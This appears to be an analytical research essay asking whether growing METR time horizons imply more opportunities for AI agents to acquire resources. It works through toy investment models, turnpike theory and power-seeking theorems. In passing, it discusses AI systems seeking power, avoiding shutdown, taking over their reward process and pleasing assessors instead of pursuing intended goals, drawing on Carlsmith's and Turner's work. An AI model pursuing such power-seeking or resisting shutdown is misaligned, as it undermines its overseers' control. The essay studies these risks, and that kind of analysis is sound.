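# What human-time task horizons do and do not reveal about accumulation opportunities

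## What does a human-time horizon measure, and why is it linked to acquiring resources?

A time horizon measures an AI system's ability in human working time. Researchers collect a set of tasks, find out how long each one takes a skilled person, and have the AI attempt them. The time horizon is the human completion time at which the AI succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, and the horizons of the best systems have doubled every few months since.

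Some readers take this growth as a sign of how AI agents (AI systems that act through tools, over many steps) will soon behave. An agent limited to five-minute tasks has little use for a plan that begins with acquiring money or computing power, but one that can manage a week's work might do better by acquiring them before pursuing its goal. Whether longer horizons support that reading depends on what a horizon measures, which is narrower than the term suggests.

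### Timing people

In 2023, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed grading AI by human time. He used the term "t-AGI" for a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get a time t for each task. A one-month AGI, for example, would have to beat experts who have a month. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) credit Ngo with the idea in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They set a standard of quality that an attempt either meets or misses and record how long people take to meet it, whereas Ngo fixes the time and compares the quality of the work.

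METR pays contractors, known as baseliners, to attempt the tasks. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of methods and estimates, baseliners generally get the same instructions and resources as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. Like new hires, they don't know the project behind each task, so they are slower than someone who works on it every day.

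Only successful attempts count towards a task's human completion time. Baseliners made 558 attempts at the tasks that take a minute or more, and 286 succeeded. For each task, Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the successful times, multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimated that ordinary averages would likewise be about 25% higher across the real data, and defended leaving out the failures because baseliners often failed for irrelevant reasons. Leaving them out does shorten the human times, since someone who gives up after six hours has shown that six hours were not enough.

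Two kinds of task have no finishing time of this sort. The first is a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each have a fixed rating of eight hours. An agent succeeds at one if it reaches the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours. The second is any other task for which METR has no reliable human time, where it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task. This second group made up only 21 of the 169 tasks used by Kwa and colleagues, but it now makes up most of the longest tasks. In the suite of 228 tasks that METR (2026) released in January, 31 are listed with a human completion time of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Arguments about long horizons therefore rely on tasks whose lengths are mostly a matter of judgement.

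### From attempts to a horizon

Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages the loop of action and response. METR runs each agent six times on every task, with limits on time and on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent got the score without doing the work, and correct those scores. Every run is counted as either a success or a failure.

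Success gets rarer as human completion time rises, and the fall is regular enough to fit with a curve. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped one that runs between 0 and 1:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task, t is the task's human completion time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 when x is 0, which happens exactly when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The fit uses the human times as data and finds the h and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures.

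For an agent with an h of 120 minutes and a β of 0.86, a task that takes a person 24 minutes gives a difference, log 120 − log 24, of about 1.61 using natural logarithms. Multiplying by β gives 1.38, and σ(1.38) is about 0.80, so the agent should succeed about 80% of the time. Its chance of success is 50% on a two-hour task, where the difference is zero, and 20% on a ten-hour task, where the difference is −1.61. Equivalently, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t) raised to the power β, so each doubling of task length cuts this agent's odds by about 45%.

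The β in the example is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time, were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. So an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon reaches even 80% reliability only on tasks no longer than about 20 to 30 minutes.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length clearly separates the first group from the second. But t is the only fact about a task that enters the formula, so two tasks with the same t get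 the same predicted chance of success, whatever work they involve.

### What the number leaves out

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI takes or how long it can run on its own. Both misreadings are common enough that METR addresses them on its page. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would try, test and revise, and they need to look up less. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may therefore finish an eight-hour task in about an hour.

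METR's note describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Because the labour must be serial, METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

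A horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it, so a phrase like "the time horizon of AI" has no definite meaning unless you specify the tasks. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the same method to other fields, it found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires viewing a computer screen and clicking, because the models were poor at interpreting images.

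### Where horizons stand

Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) on their first set of tasks. Between those releases, the best models' horizon doubled every 207 days on average. METR's estimates from its January 2026 task suite show faster recent growth, with a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

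Even forecasters who knew the trend well underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be around 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by early March. In May, METR warned on its page that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks.

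Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite adds tasks with much longer human times, most of them estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that draws partly on reporting by The Information. The article puts the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months (110 days). If that pace held, horizons would grow from 40 hours to 167, which METR counts as a working month, in about seven and a half months. The first paper's extrapolation had placed that milestone between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

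The same article reports much lower estimates from Ramez Naam, an author and investor. He used data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published about real-world tasks to estimate 80% horizons of about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. These figures are third-hand, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but a gap in that direction is consistent with METR's findings on less tidy tasks.

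Even within METR's own tasks, single estimates have historically been uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The growth rate is more robust. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The shape of the fitted curve is also in some dispute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds it nearly flat for tasks between two and 30 minutes.

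### Instrumental convergence

The link to acquiring resources comes from an older argument. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took care to prevent it, because these things help with nearly any goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. For example, an agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to sell furniture could both use more money and computing power. The thesis does not establish how long it takes for the benefits of acquiring resources to outweigh the effort, or whether a particular job is big enough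 for them to do so.

### The inference from longer horizons

Time horizons seem to fill that gap. Means are anything an agent can acquire during a task and use again in it, such as money, compute, access, tools, helpers or knowledge. Acquiring them takes effort now and brings a return later. Suppose a programmer can spend an hour writing a script that doubles the speed of all the remaining work. On a 90-minute job this is a mistake, because the hour of preparation plus 45 minutes of faster work comes to 105 minutes. The script breaks even on a two-hour job and cuts a ten-hour job to six hours. For a given tool, then, a longer job favours the investment.

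An acquisitive strategy is a plan that spends early effort on getting resources beyond those provided. Such a strategy may be permitted, as writing a script usually is, or not, as with taking over someone else's server. A task offers an accumulation opportunity when an agent does better by first building up resources than by working directly on the goal.

1. Time horizons are growing, so agents can complete tasks that take skilled people longer and longer.
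2. Tasks that take people longer leave more time for early investment in means to pay for itself. *This step assumes that human completion time tracks accumulation opportunity.*
3. So acquisitive strategies will pay more often in the tasks that agents can complete.

The first premise is well supported for software and related work, despite doubts about individual figures, and the argument depends mostly on the second. The conclusion is about what would benefit agents. Predicting that they will actually pursue resources also requires assuming that they notice the opportunity and that neither their training nor their instructions hold them back.

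Its appeal comes from cases like the programmer's script, which compare a job with a longer version of the same job. When horizons grow, however, agents move to a different set of tasks, which might take people longer for any number of reasons. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the first results, suggests that human time predicts failure so well because agents seem to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills that single steps require. If that is right, a rising horizon mainly indicates that agents can keep a long sequence going without a fatal mistake. A long sequence may contain no point at which a stock of money or an extra machine would have shortened the rest.

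Everyday experience also makes the premise seem plausible, because projects that take months often begin with raising money, hiring and buying equipment. But these projects differ from the tasks METR used for its estimates, which were all self-contained. As METR points out in its note, most of the months-long work that people do involves collaboration.

The second premise concerns the time available for an investment to prove worthwhile, and for an agent that time is its own rather than a person's. If an agent does everything ten times faster than a person, including writing scripts, the programmer's calculation gives the same answer with every time divided by ten. But the agent doesn't control how quickly some resources arrive. If a supplier takes three days to deliver a machine to any customer, an agent that can finish a ten-hour task in one hour has less reason to wait for the machine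 than a person would.

If human completion time tracks accumulation opportunity, as the second premise assumes, then tasks that take a person ten minutes should offer an agent very little worth acquiring, and agents working on them should seldom look for resources.

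## How can two tasks of the same length differ in what accumulation is worth?

Two tasks can take a skilled person the same number of hours even though accumulating resources is pointless in one and saves a lot of time in the other. A small model with invented numbers shows which features of a task determine whether accumulation is worthwhile.

### Two tasks of about 24 hours

Task A has 24 one-hour steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. The steps are so different that nothing a worker builds or learns in one speeds up the others. Task A takes 24 hours, and no preparation can shorten it.

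In Task B, a worker must produce 40 units. The worker starts at one unit an hour but can stop producing at any time to work on raising the rate, for example by improving the software that does the job. During that work the rate grows by 10% an hour, continuously compounded, so after s hours of it the worker can produce e^(0.1s) units an hour.

All the investment should come before the production. Investing multiplies the rate by the same factor whenever the worker does it, while an hour of production yields more once the rate has gone up. That leaves only s to choose. Making 40 units at the higher rate takes 40e^(−0.1s) hours, so the whole task takes

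T(s) = s + 40e^(−0.1s)

At the start, investing saves production time four times as fast as it uses time up. After s hours this ratio has fallen to 4e^(−0.1s), and the worker should stop investing when it reaches 1, at s = 10 ln 4, or about 13.9 hours. The worker then produces four units an hour and makes the 40 units in another 10 hours, for a total of about 23.9 hours. A worker who starts producing at once needs 40 hours.

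If the baseliners found this plan, a time-horizon study would list both A and B as tasks of about 24 hours. They differ in their speed-up from investment, which is the time a task takes with fixed means divided by the time it takes when the worker can build up those means. For A this is 24/24, or 1, so there is no accumulation opportunity. For B it is 40/23.9, or about 1.7.

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, December 1999) applies the same arithmetic to the real decision of when to buy a computer. The speed available at a given price was doubling every 18 months, so a research group with a long enough calculation could finish sooner by waiting for a faster machine. Calculations that would take less than 26 months on a current machine should start at once. One that would take 41.2 months finishes about three months earlier if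 the group waits a year before buying.

Their solution applies to any task like B. Let N be the hours the task takes without investment and g the hourly growth rate of the worker's means. Investing saves time only if gN is greater than 1, and the speed-up is then gN/(1 + ln gN). For B, gN is 4. The task's length affects the speed-up only through the product gN. In task A nothing grows, so g is zero, and a version with 2,400 steps would give no more reason to accumulate than the version with 24.

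### A baseliner who never invests

B counts as a 24-hour task only if the person being timed invests. A baseliner who never invests takes 40 hours, so B enters the data as a 40-hour task. With one baseliner of each kind, the geometric mean would be about 31 hours. For an agent with a 24-hour horizon and the β of 0.86 used earlier, relabeling B from 24 to 40 hours lowers the predicted chance of success from 50% to 39%, even though the work is the same.

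Skilled people do miss such opportunities. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of firms trying to improve how they worked. Repenning and Sterman point out that an hour of production gives an hour's output, while an hour spent on improvement can raise the output of every later hour. Yet in most of these firms, people under pressure to meet targets cut back on improvement to keep producing. They then fell further behind as their equipment and methods deteriorated, which left even less time for improvement.

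METR puts baseliners under similar pressure by asking them to finish as quickly as possible. The parallel is loose, because a contractor with one job of known size has an easier decision than a factory manager whose orders never stop. But if baseliners do tend to start producing at once, their times on tasks with accumulation opportunities will be longer than necessary. Longer tasks would then seem to offer more opportunities partly because baseliners had failed to use them.

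Good investors would push the recorded times the other way. For a worker who follows the best plan, doubling the output that B requires adds only 6.9 hours. A version of B that requires 4,000 units would take that worker about 70 hours, while someone who never invests would need 4,000 hours, about 57 times as long. In a list of human times, this version would appear next to ordinary two-week projects.

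### Acquiring something once

Most acquisitions do not compound. Like the programmer's script, a password or a faster machine costs time once and speeds up the work from then on. Suppose that an acquisition costs c hours and multiplies speed by m. A task that would take N hours without the acquisition takes c + N/m hours with it, so acquiring pays when

N > cm/(m − 1)

If the acquisition takes half an hour and triples the worker's speed, the threshold is 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75 hours, or 45 minutes. On a 45-minute task, the worker would spend 30 minutes acquiring and 15 working, and gain nothing. The speed-up is 1.2 on a one-hour task and 2.8 on a 24-hour task. It approaches but never reaches 3 as tasks get longer, so extra length soon adds little. Investment speeds up a one-hour task where this acquisition is available more than it speeds up the 24-hour task A.

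The same condition appears, in different notation, in *Cookie Clicker* (Demaine, Ito and colleagues, 2018), which analyses an online game where players spend cookies on items that produce more cookies. The paper proves that the fastest way to reach a target number of cookies is to buy items as soon as one has enough cookies, then stop buying and wait. Players buy the items with their own output, so they have to produce before they can invest, but the best plan still has two phases, as in task B.

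Even very short tasks can meet the condition. If an acquisition takes two minutes and makes the work ten times as fast, it saves time on any task longer than about two minutes and 13 seconds, and it cuts a ten-minute task to three minutes. If the acquisition succeeds only with probability q, and failure leaves the worker's speed unchanged, the threshold rises to cm/(q(m − 1)). For the half-hour acquisition, an even chance of success raises the threshold from 45 minutes to 90.

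### Long chains of similar steps

A task with many steps that must be done in order can still reward accumulation. Task C has 60 one-hour steps, each of which again needs the result of the last, but this time the steps resemble one another. Each might convert one part of a program to a new format so that it fits the part before it. In four hours the worker can write a tool that cuts every step to 20 minutes.

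With the tool, C takes 4 + 60/3 = 24 hours, the same as A. Without it, C takes 60 hours, so its speed-up from investment is 2.5, higher than B's. The worker recovers the time spent building the tool after six steps. Sequential depth is the smallest number of steps that someone must do one after another, and C's is much greater than A's. The tool is worthwhile because the worker uses it 60 times, whereas in A a tool built for one step would be useless at the next.

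*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separates a task's depth from the amount of work it involves. It contrasts a hundred independent renamings, which involve much work but little dependency, with moving a program's data format, storage, interface and client to a new version, where each stage builds on the last.

In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) measured the depth of tasks in which an agent types commands and reads their output. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent can choose its next commands only after reading the last output. They estimated it by telling models how many turns they had and looking for the smallest limit under which a model still passed. They sampled 734 tasks from six existing sets. Of the machine-generated tasks that the models could solve, 94% needed no more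 than three turns, even though about a tenth had reference solutions of more than 226 lines.

So a task can be large without being deep. But neither size nor depth measures whether the steps are alike, which is how A differs from C. Both have a long chain of dependent steps, and a measure of depth would only rank C as deeper than A.

An agent's earlier work can also make later steps harder. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a test in which agents repair a series of bugs in the same code. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each repair started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Similarly, a tool with an undetected fault could damage all 60 steps of task C.

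### Reuse without length

A tool can also be worth building if it is used for many independent jobs. Such work has width, meaning that many people could do it in parallel. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) studied an extreme case, in which agents had millions of similar items to process and could decide how to do it, for instance by training a small model or writing a program. Either option has a building cost plus a cost for each use, while putting every item to the large model separately costs the same amount each time.

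One workload was to judge how relevant a product was to a shopper's search, for 2.62 million search-product pairs. Having Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 judge every pair would have cost an estimated $17,273. When Opus 5 instead worked as an agent and built its own solution, the reported cost averaged $26.28, about 657 times less. At those prices, building a solution breaks even with judging each pair directly at roughly 4,000 pairs.

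The solution that produced this saving kept only about 82% of the model's score on the task. Results elsewhere were often worse. Across ten models and three workloads, 48 of 60 runs scored clearly below what the same model achieved by answering directly. Even so, the example shows a very large return on investment for a job whose unit is one judgement about one product, which would take a person very little time as METR counts it.

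The worker usually has to predict reuse. According to *Strategic housing decisions and the evolution of urban settlements*, field studies of the Basarwa and Bakgalagadi in Botswana found that people put more into a dwelling the longer they expected to stay. Length matters here because people reuse the same dwelling every extra night.

When future tasks are less predictable, it can be best to wait before investing. Wang and Xu (2026), in *AllocBench*, gave models a series of 60 problems from eight families and let them write at most three reusable scripts. Three of the families came up about 13 to 23 times each and the other five between one and six times, but the models did not know which families were the common ones. The best policy is to write a script for a family only once it recurs. Four models mostly followed this policy when the problems were presented as coloured balls to keep or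 pass over, committing at first sight in 4% to 28% of cases. When they had to write and run real scripts, they committed at first sight in 88% to 100% of cases. A model with an opportunity to accumulate may therefore invest badly, even if it can handle the same choice in the abstract.

Making something reusable may not be worthwhile if it will be used only a few times. In *EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), each task typically contained five to ten related problems. Agents that first wrote themselves reusable instructions used between 2.5 and nearly five times as many tokens in total as agents that started on the problems immediately. With one of the two agent systems tested, four of the five models' scores changed by less than four percentage points, and the fifth fell from 78% to 5%. The best plan for most of these tasks would have been to skip the instructions, just as the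 best plan for task A is to start on the first step.

### Growth, caps and rising costs

The speed-up in task B depends heavily on how fast the worker's means grow. In the table, the 40 units stay fixed and only that rate changes.

| Growth rate per hour | Hours investing | Total hours | Speed-up from investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% or less | 0 | 40 | 1 |
| 5% | 13.9 | 33.9 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 13.9 | 23.9 | 1.7 |
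| 20% | 10.4 | 15.4 | 2.6 |

Doubling the growth rate has the same effect on the speed-up as doubling the amount of work. At 10% growth, a task of 80 units also has a speed-up of 2.6. A longer task can favour accumulation in this sense, but only if its means keep growing at the same rate.

Growth usually stops eventually. *Simulations* (2012) sets up the same calculation about waiting for faster computers, and warns that the extrapolated growth in speed will fail at some point. Suppose the worker in task B can never exceed two units an hour. The best plan is then to invest for 6.9 hours, until the rate reaches that cap, and produce for 20 hours, which gives a speed-up of 1.5. In the version with 4,000 units, the same cap reduces the speed-up from 57 to just under 2.

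The speed-up is also limited when the tools and other resources a worker acquires help with only part of a job. If half of the original working time is spent on something no tool can shorten, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, the speed-up cannot exceed a factor of 2, however much the worker acquires.

Rising prices slow accumulation down too. In the real Cookie Clicker, each purchase of an item raises its price by 15%. Suppose a player's target is a thousand times the first item's price, and each item adds as much to production as the player had at the start. By the condition that Demaine and colleagues derive, the player should buy 999 items if the price never changes, but only 26 if it rises by 15% each time.

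Means can also wear out, as worker bees do. In *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects*, Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues (2007) modelled when a colony that lives for one season should switch from raising workers to raising the males and future queens that carry on the line. They estimated that 95% of workers in one species survive each foraging day and that each provisions about 0.15 eggs a day, so a colony that raises only workers grows by 10% a day. Under constant conditions, the best plan is to raise only workers and then switch abruptly. The best time to switch depends on the length of the season, how productive the workers are and how fast they die.

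When a colony's productivity does not rise in proportion to its size, raising workers and reproductives at the same time can be better than switching abruptly from one to the other, according to *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies*. Likewise, an agent that benefits from accumulation does not have to finish accumulating before it starts on its goal.

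### What the environment offers

All of these calculations assume that there is something to acquire. If the worker in task B has a locked computer and can't change the software, B takes 40 hours and has a speed-up of 1, even though the instructions still specify the same 40 units. The environment can also make investment unavoidable. Sonthalia and colleagues gave each agent a graphics processor, internet access and a budget of five million tokens, far too few to run every item through the large model, so the agents had to find a method that used fewer tokens to process the whole workload.

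Human times reflect such differences only if people and agents can acquire the same things. METR generally gives both the same starting resources, but they may not be able to use them in the same ways. An agent that can call its own model could set up extra copies of itself within minutes, while a baseliner working alone has no equivalent. If those copies made the task much faster, the agent would have an accumulation opportunity that the human time would not reflect.

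## Does theory tie the value of acquiring means to the length of a task?

Tasks A, B and C show that a long task need not reward accumulation, but longer tasks might still usually reward it more. This weaker claim could draw support from theorems about power-seeking, economic models of growth, or an argument that any AI good at long tasks will pursue goals persistently. Each connects the value of acquiring means to a long "horizon" of some kind, though seldom to how long a task takes a human.

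### Four meanings of "horizon"

In METR's work, a horizon is the time a human takes to complete a task. Other researchers use the word for the number of actions an agent must take. In theories of power-seeking, it usually means how far ahead the agent's goal reaches, or how much the agent values distant outcomes. In work on training, it can mean the length of an episode, the period over which training rewards or penalises a model for the results of its actions.

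The time a task takes a person doesn't reliably indicate how many actions it requires. A single command can start a calculation that would take a person weeks by hand, while an online form might require a hundred clicks but take only ten minutes.

In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines how the length of training episodes relates to how far ahead a model's goals reach. If episodes last a month, training adjusts the model according to what its actions cause within that month. Training then penalises the model for ignoring next week, but it can't penalise the model for ignoring the year five trillion, because nothing that happens then can affect the training. Training with five-minute episodes can't do so either, so neither length directly pushes a model towards goals that reach beyond the episode. Carlsmith still suspects that longer episodes make such goals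 somewhat more likely, since they give the model practice in reasoning about distant consequences. He admits that part of this intuition is hazy and that he can't see how to justify it.

Developers may also want an AI to have goals that extend beyond the longest episode they can train it on. A company that wants an AI to maximise profit over the next year can't train it on many year-long attempts, because there isn't time. It could instead reward short-term behaviour that seems likely to lead to profit later. If that worked, the AI would have a long-term goal despite being trained on short episodes. But it might learn to please its assessors instead.

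An AI that cares only about the near future can still do long tasks. In an example from Carlsmith, someone wants to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year. They repeatedly ask an AI for the next step as circumstances change, and reward it if the step looks good. The AI cares only about the immediate reward. If the person can recognise good steps but can't invent them, the AI's best way to earn each reward is to propose steps that really lead to the billion dollars. The project takes a year, but the AI has no reason of its own to want more resources six months from now.

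Developers can also care about the distant outcome of a short task. For example, they train chatbots to refuse to help build a bomb even if it would not go off for a decade, although the conversation takes only a minute.

How far into the future an agent's goal extends determines which returns from accumulation matter to it. Carlsmith points out that a model seeking reward within a month-long episode would have an incentive to help take over the reward process if doing so increased its reward within the month. A takeover that required six weeks would be worth nothing to it. A 50% time horizon of 40 hours does not show how far ahead an agent's goal extends, or whether the goal has a time limit at all.

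### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presents a formal theory of when the best behaviour for most goals involves seeking power. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function represents a goal by giving every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximises total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

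The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. With a γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value. With a γ of 0.5, a reward 10 steps away counts for about 0.1%.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is the reward that an optimal agent could expect after leaving it, averaged over many reward functions:

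POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts at s. R(s) is the reward at s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and cannot affect it. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever, as it might be after a shutdown, has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

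The discount factor matters when a choice has delayed effects. Suppose the agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but has to come back after every visit. Its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). When γ is close to 0, this is about 2/3, the same as with a free choice between the two states, because almost all the weight is on the next step. It falls to 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because the steps spent coming back then carry nearly as much weight.

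### Why most goals favour keeping options open

The main argument depends on symmetry. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the right side contains a copy of everything on the left plus at least one more worthwhile option. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes going right better. Each goal that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so at least as many reshufflings of a given set of rewards favour right as favour left. Turner and colleagues prove that going right also tends to give the agent more power.

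This result holds for every discount factor, so it applies even to very short-sighted agents, although the two sides may tie when γ is 0. But it requires an environment in which one set of options contains an exact copy of another, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to satisfy.

Their other main theorem applies to many more environments, but only when γ equals 1. The agent then maximises its average reward over an endless run, so only the states where it ends up matter. For most reward functions, it is best to end up in the larger of two comparable sets of final states. In the video game Pac-Man, letting a ghost catch the player leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues conclude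 that, for the same reason, such agents would tend to avoid being shut down.

When γ equals 1, however, delay carries no penalty. A detour of a million steps is as good as a detour of one step if both lead to the same final states. We therefore can't use the theorem to work out how long a task must be before acquiring something is worth the time it takes. The task in the model also never ends, since the agent collects reward forever, even in a state it can't leave.

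The theorems are also about keeping options available, which is different from accumulating money or computing power. Turner and colleagues offer resource accumulation only as a conjecture, for agents with γ close to 1. They also describe an environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average over goals, so a few goals that benefit greatly from a position can raise its power even if most goals would be better served elsewhere.

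The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully. Real agents are rarely optimal and rarely observe everything relevant. In a later version of the paper, Turner and colleagues add that a reward function may not describe what a trained agent is trying to achieve, because rewards shape a model during training but don't guarantee that it will seek reward elsewhere. They make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible.

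### Patience is not task length

In a simple example, an agent with discount factor γ earns one unit of reward per step, with no end date. It can stop earning for ten steps to acquire a tool that triples its income from then on. Working directly is worth 1/(1 − γ), while getting the tool first is worth 3γ¹⁰/(1 − γ). The tool is therefore worth acquiring if 3γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, which requires a γ above about 0.896. Because the job has no end, the choice depends on the agent's patience and not on the job's length.

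If the agent gets a single reward when it finishes a job, then for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, it does best to finish as soon as possible. The earlier break-even rule for a single acquisition therefore holds however patient the agent is. A tool that takes ten steps to acquire and triples the speed of work is worth getting on any job of more than 15 steps, whether γ is 0.5 or 0.99.

Tasks with a fixed deliverable are closer to the second case, so a theorem about far-sighted agents adds little to a direct calculation of what the means would save. An agent running a business is closer to the first case, since the business's owner gets profits along the way and has to decide how much to reinvest.

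Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and his colleagues measured power in gridworlds, which are simple simulated grids where an agent moves between neighbouring cells. They drew many random reward functions, calculated the optimal policy for each, and averaged the results to find the power of each cell. On a three-by-three grid, the centre had more power than a corner because it is close to more of the other cells.

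They then kept a maze fixed and changed only the discount factor. With a γ of 0.01, what lay beyond the next few steps hardly mattered, so all the junctions had about the same power, more than the corridors, which had more than the dead ends. With a γ of 0.99, power was concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze, and two junctions with the same number of exits could differ greatly in power. In one such pair, one junction was at least ten steps from the maze's bottom-right corner, while the other was within seven steps of every cell. The same change appeared on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

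The experiments support the idea that far-sighted agents with different goals value the same positions. Harris also extended the measure to pairs of agents and found that agents with unrelated goals tended to compete over these positions. But the maze was the same size throughout, so the results show the effect of patience, not of longer tasks. A short-sighted agent on the large grid still valued nearby options most.

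The agents in these single-agent experiments also could not accumulate anything. Their power came from their position, and they lost it when they moved away. In a reply to a reader, Harris described a hypothetical case of accumulation in which an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible first increases its power, perhaps by turning the Earth into computing hardware useful for almost any goal, and then uses up that power to make paperclips. He proposed testing the idea on a small scale by following an agent through a maze to see whether its power rises as it reaches a junction, then falls as it approaches its goal.

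### When a long span does favour growth

A theorem in economics connects accumulation to duration much more directly. In *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958), Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow considered a planner who starts with some stocks of goods and wants to end up with as much as possible of a different mix. One mix makes the whole economy grow fastest. Over a short period, the planner should move more or less directly towards the desired mix. Over a long enough period, the planner should first move close to the fastest-growing mix, stay near it for most of the time, and turn towards the desired mix only near the end. They compared this to a driver on a long journey who goes out of the way to use a motorway, or turnpike.

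In a simplified case with invented numbers, the mix that the planner wants at the end grows by 2% a year, while the fastest-growing mix grows by 5%. Each switch between them destroys 10% of the stock. After T years, switching to the faster mix and back leaves 0.81 × 1.05ᵀ units for every unit at the start, compared with 1.02ᵀ for keeping the desired mix throughout. Switching leaves more only if the planner has more than about 7.3 years. Over 50 years, it leaves nearly three and a half times as much.

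Mathematical versions of the theorem are stronger than this example suggests. Radner's *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States* proved that, under certain conditions, the number of periods a best path spends away from the fastest-growth path has a limit that does not depend on the path's total length. If the limit were 12 periods, a best path of 24 periods could spend half its time away from the fastest-growth path, but one of 1,200 periods could spend no more than 1%. Similarly, the best plan for Task B always ends with ten hours of production, whether the worker needs 40 units or 4,000, and all the extra time needed for a larger target goes into growth.

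Turnpike theory is probably the best theoretical support for the premise that longer tasks favour accumulation. It resembles instrumental convergence, since planners with quite different final goals should follow nearly the same path in the middle. Turner and colleagues cite it as an earlier study of such convergence.

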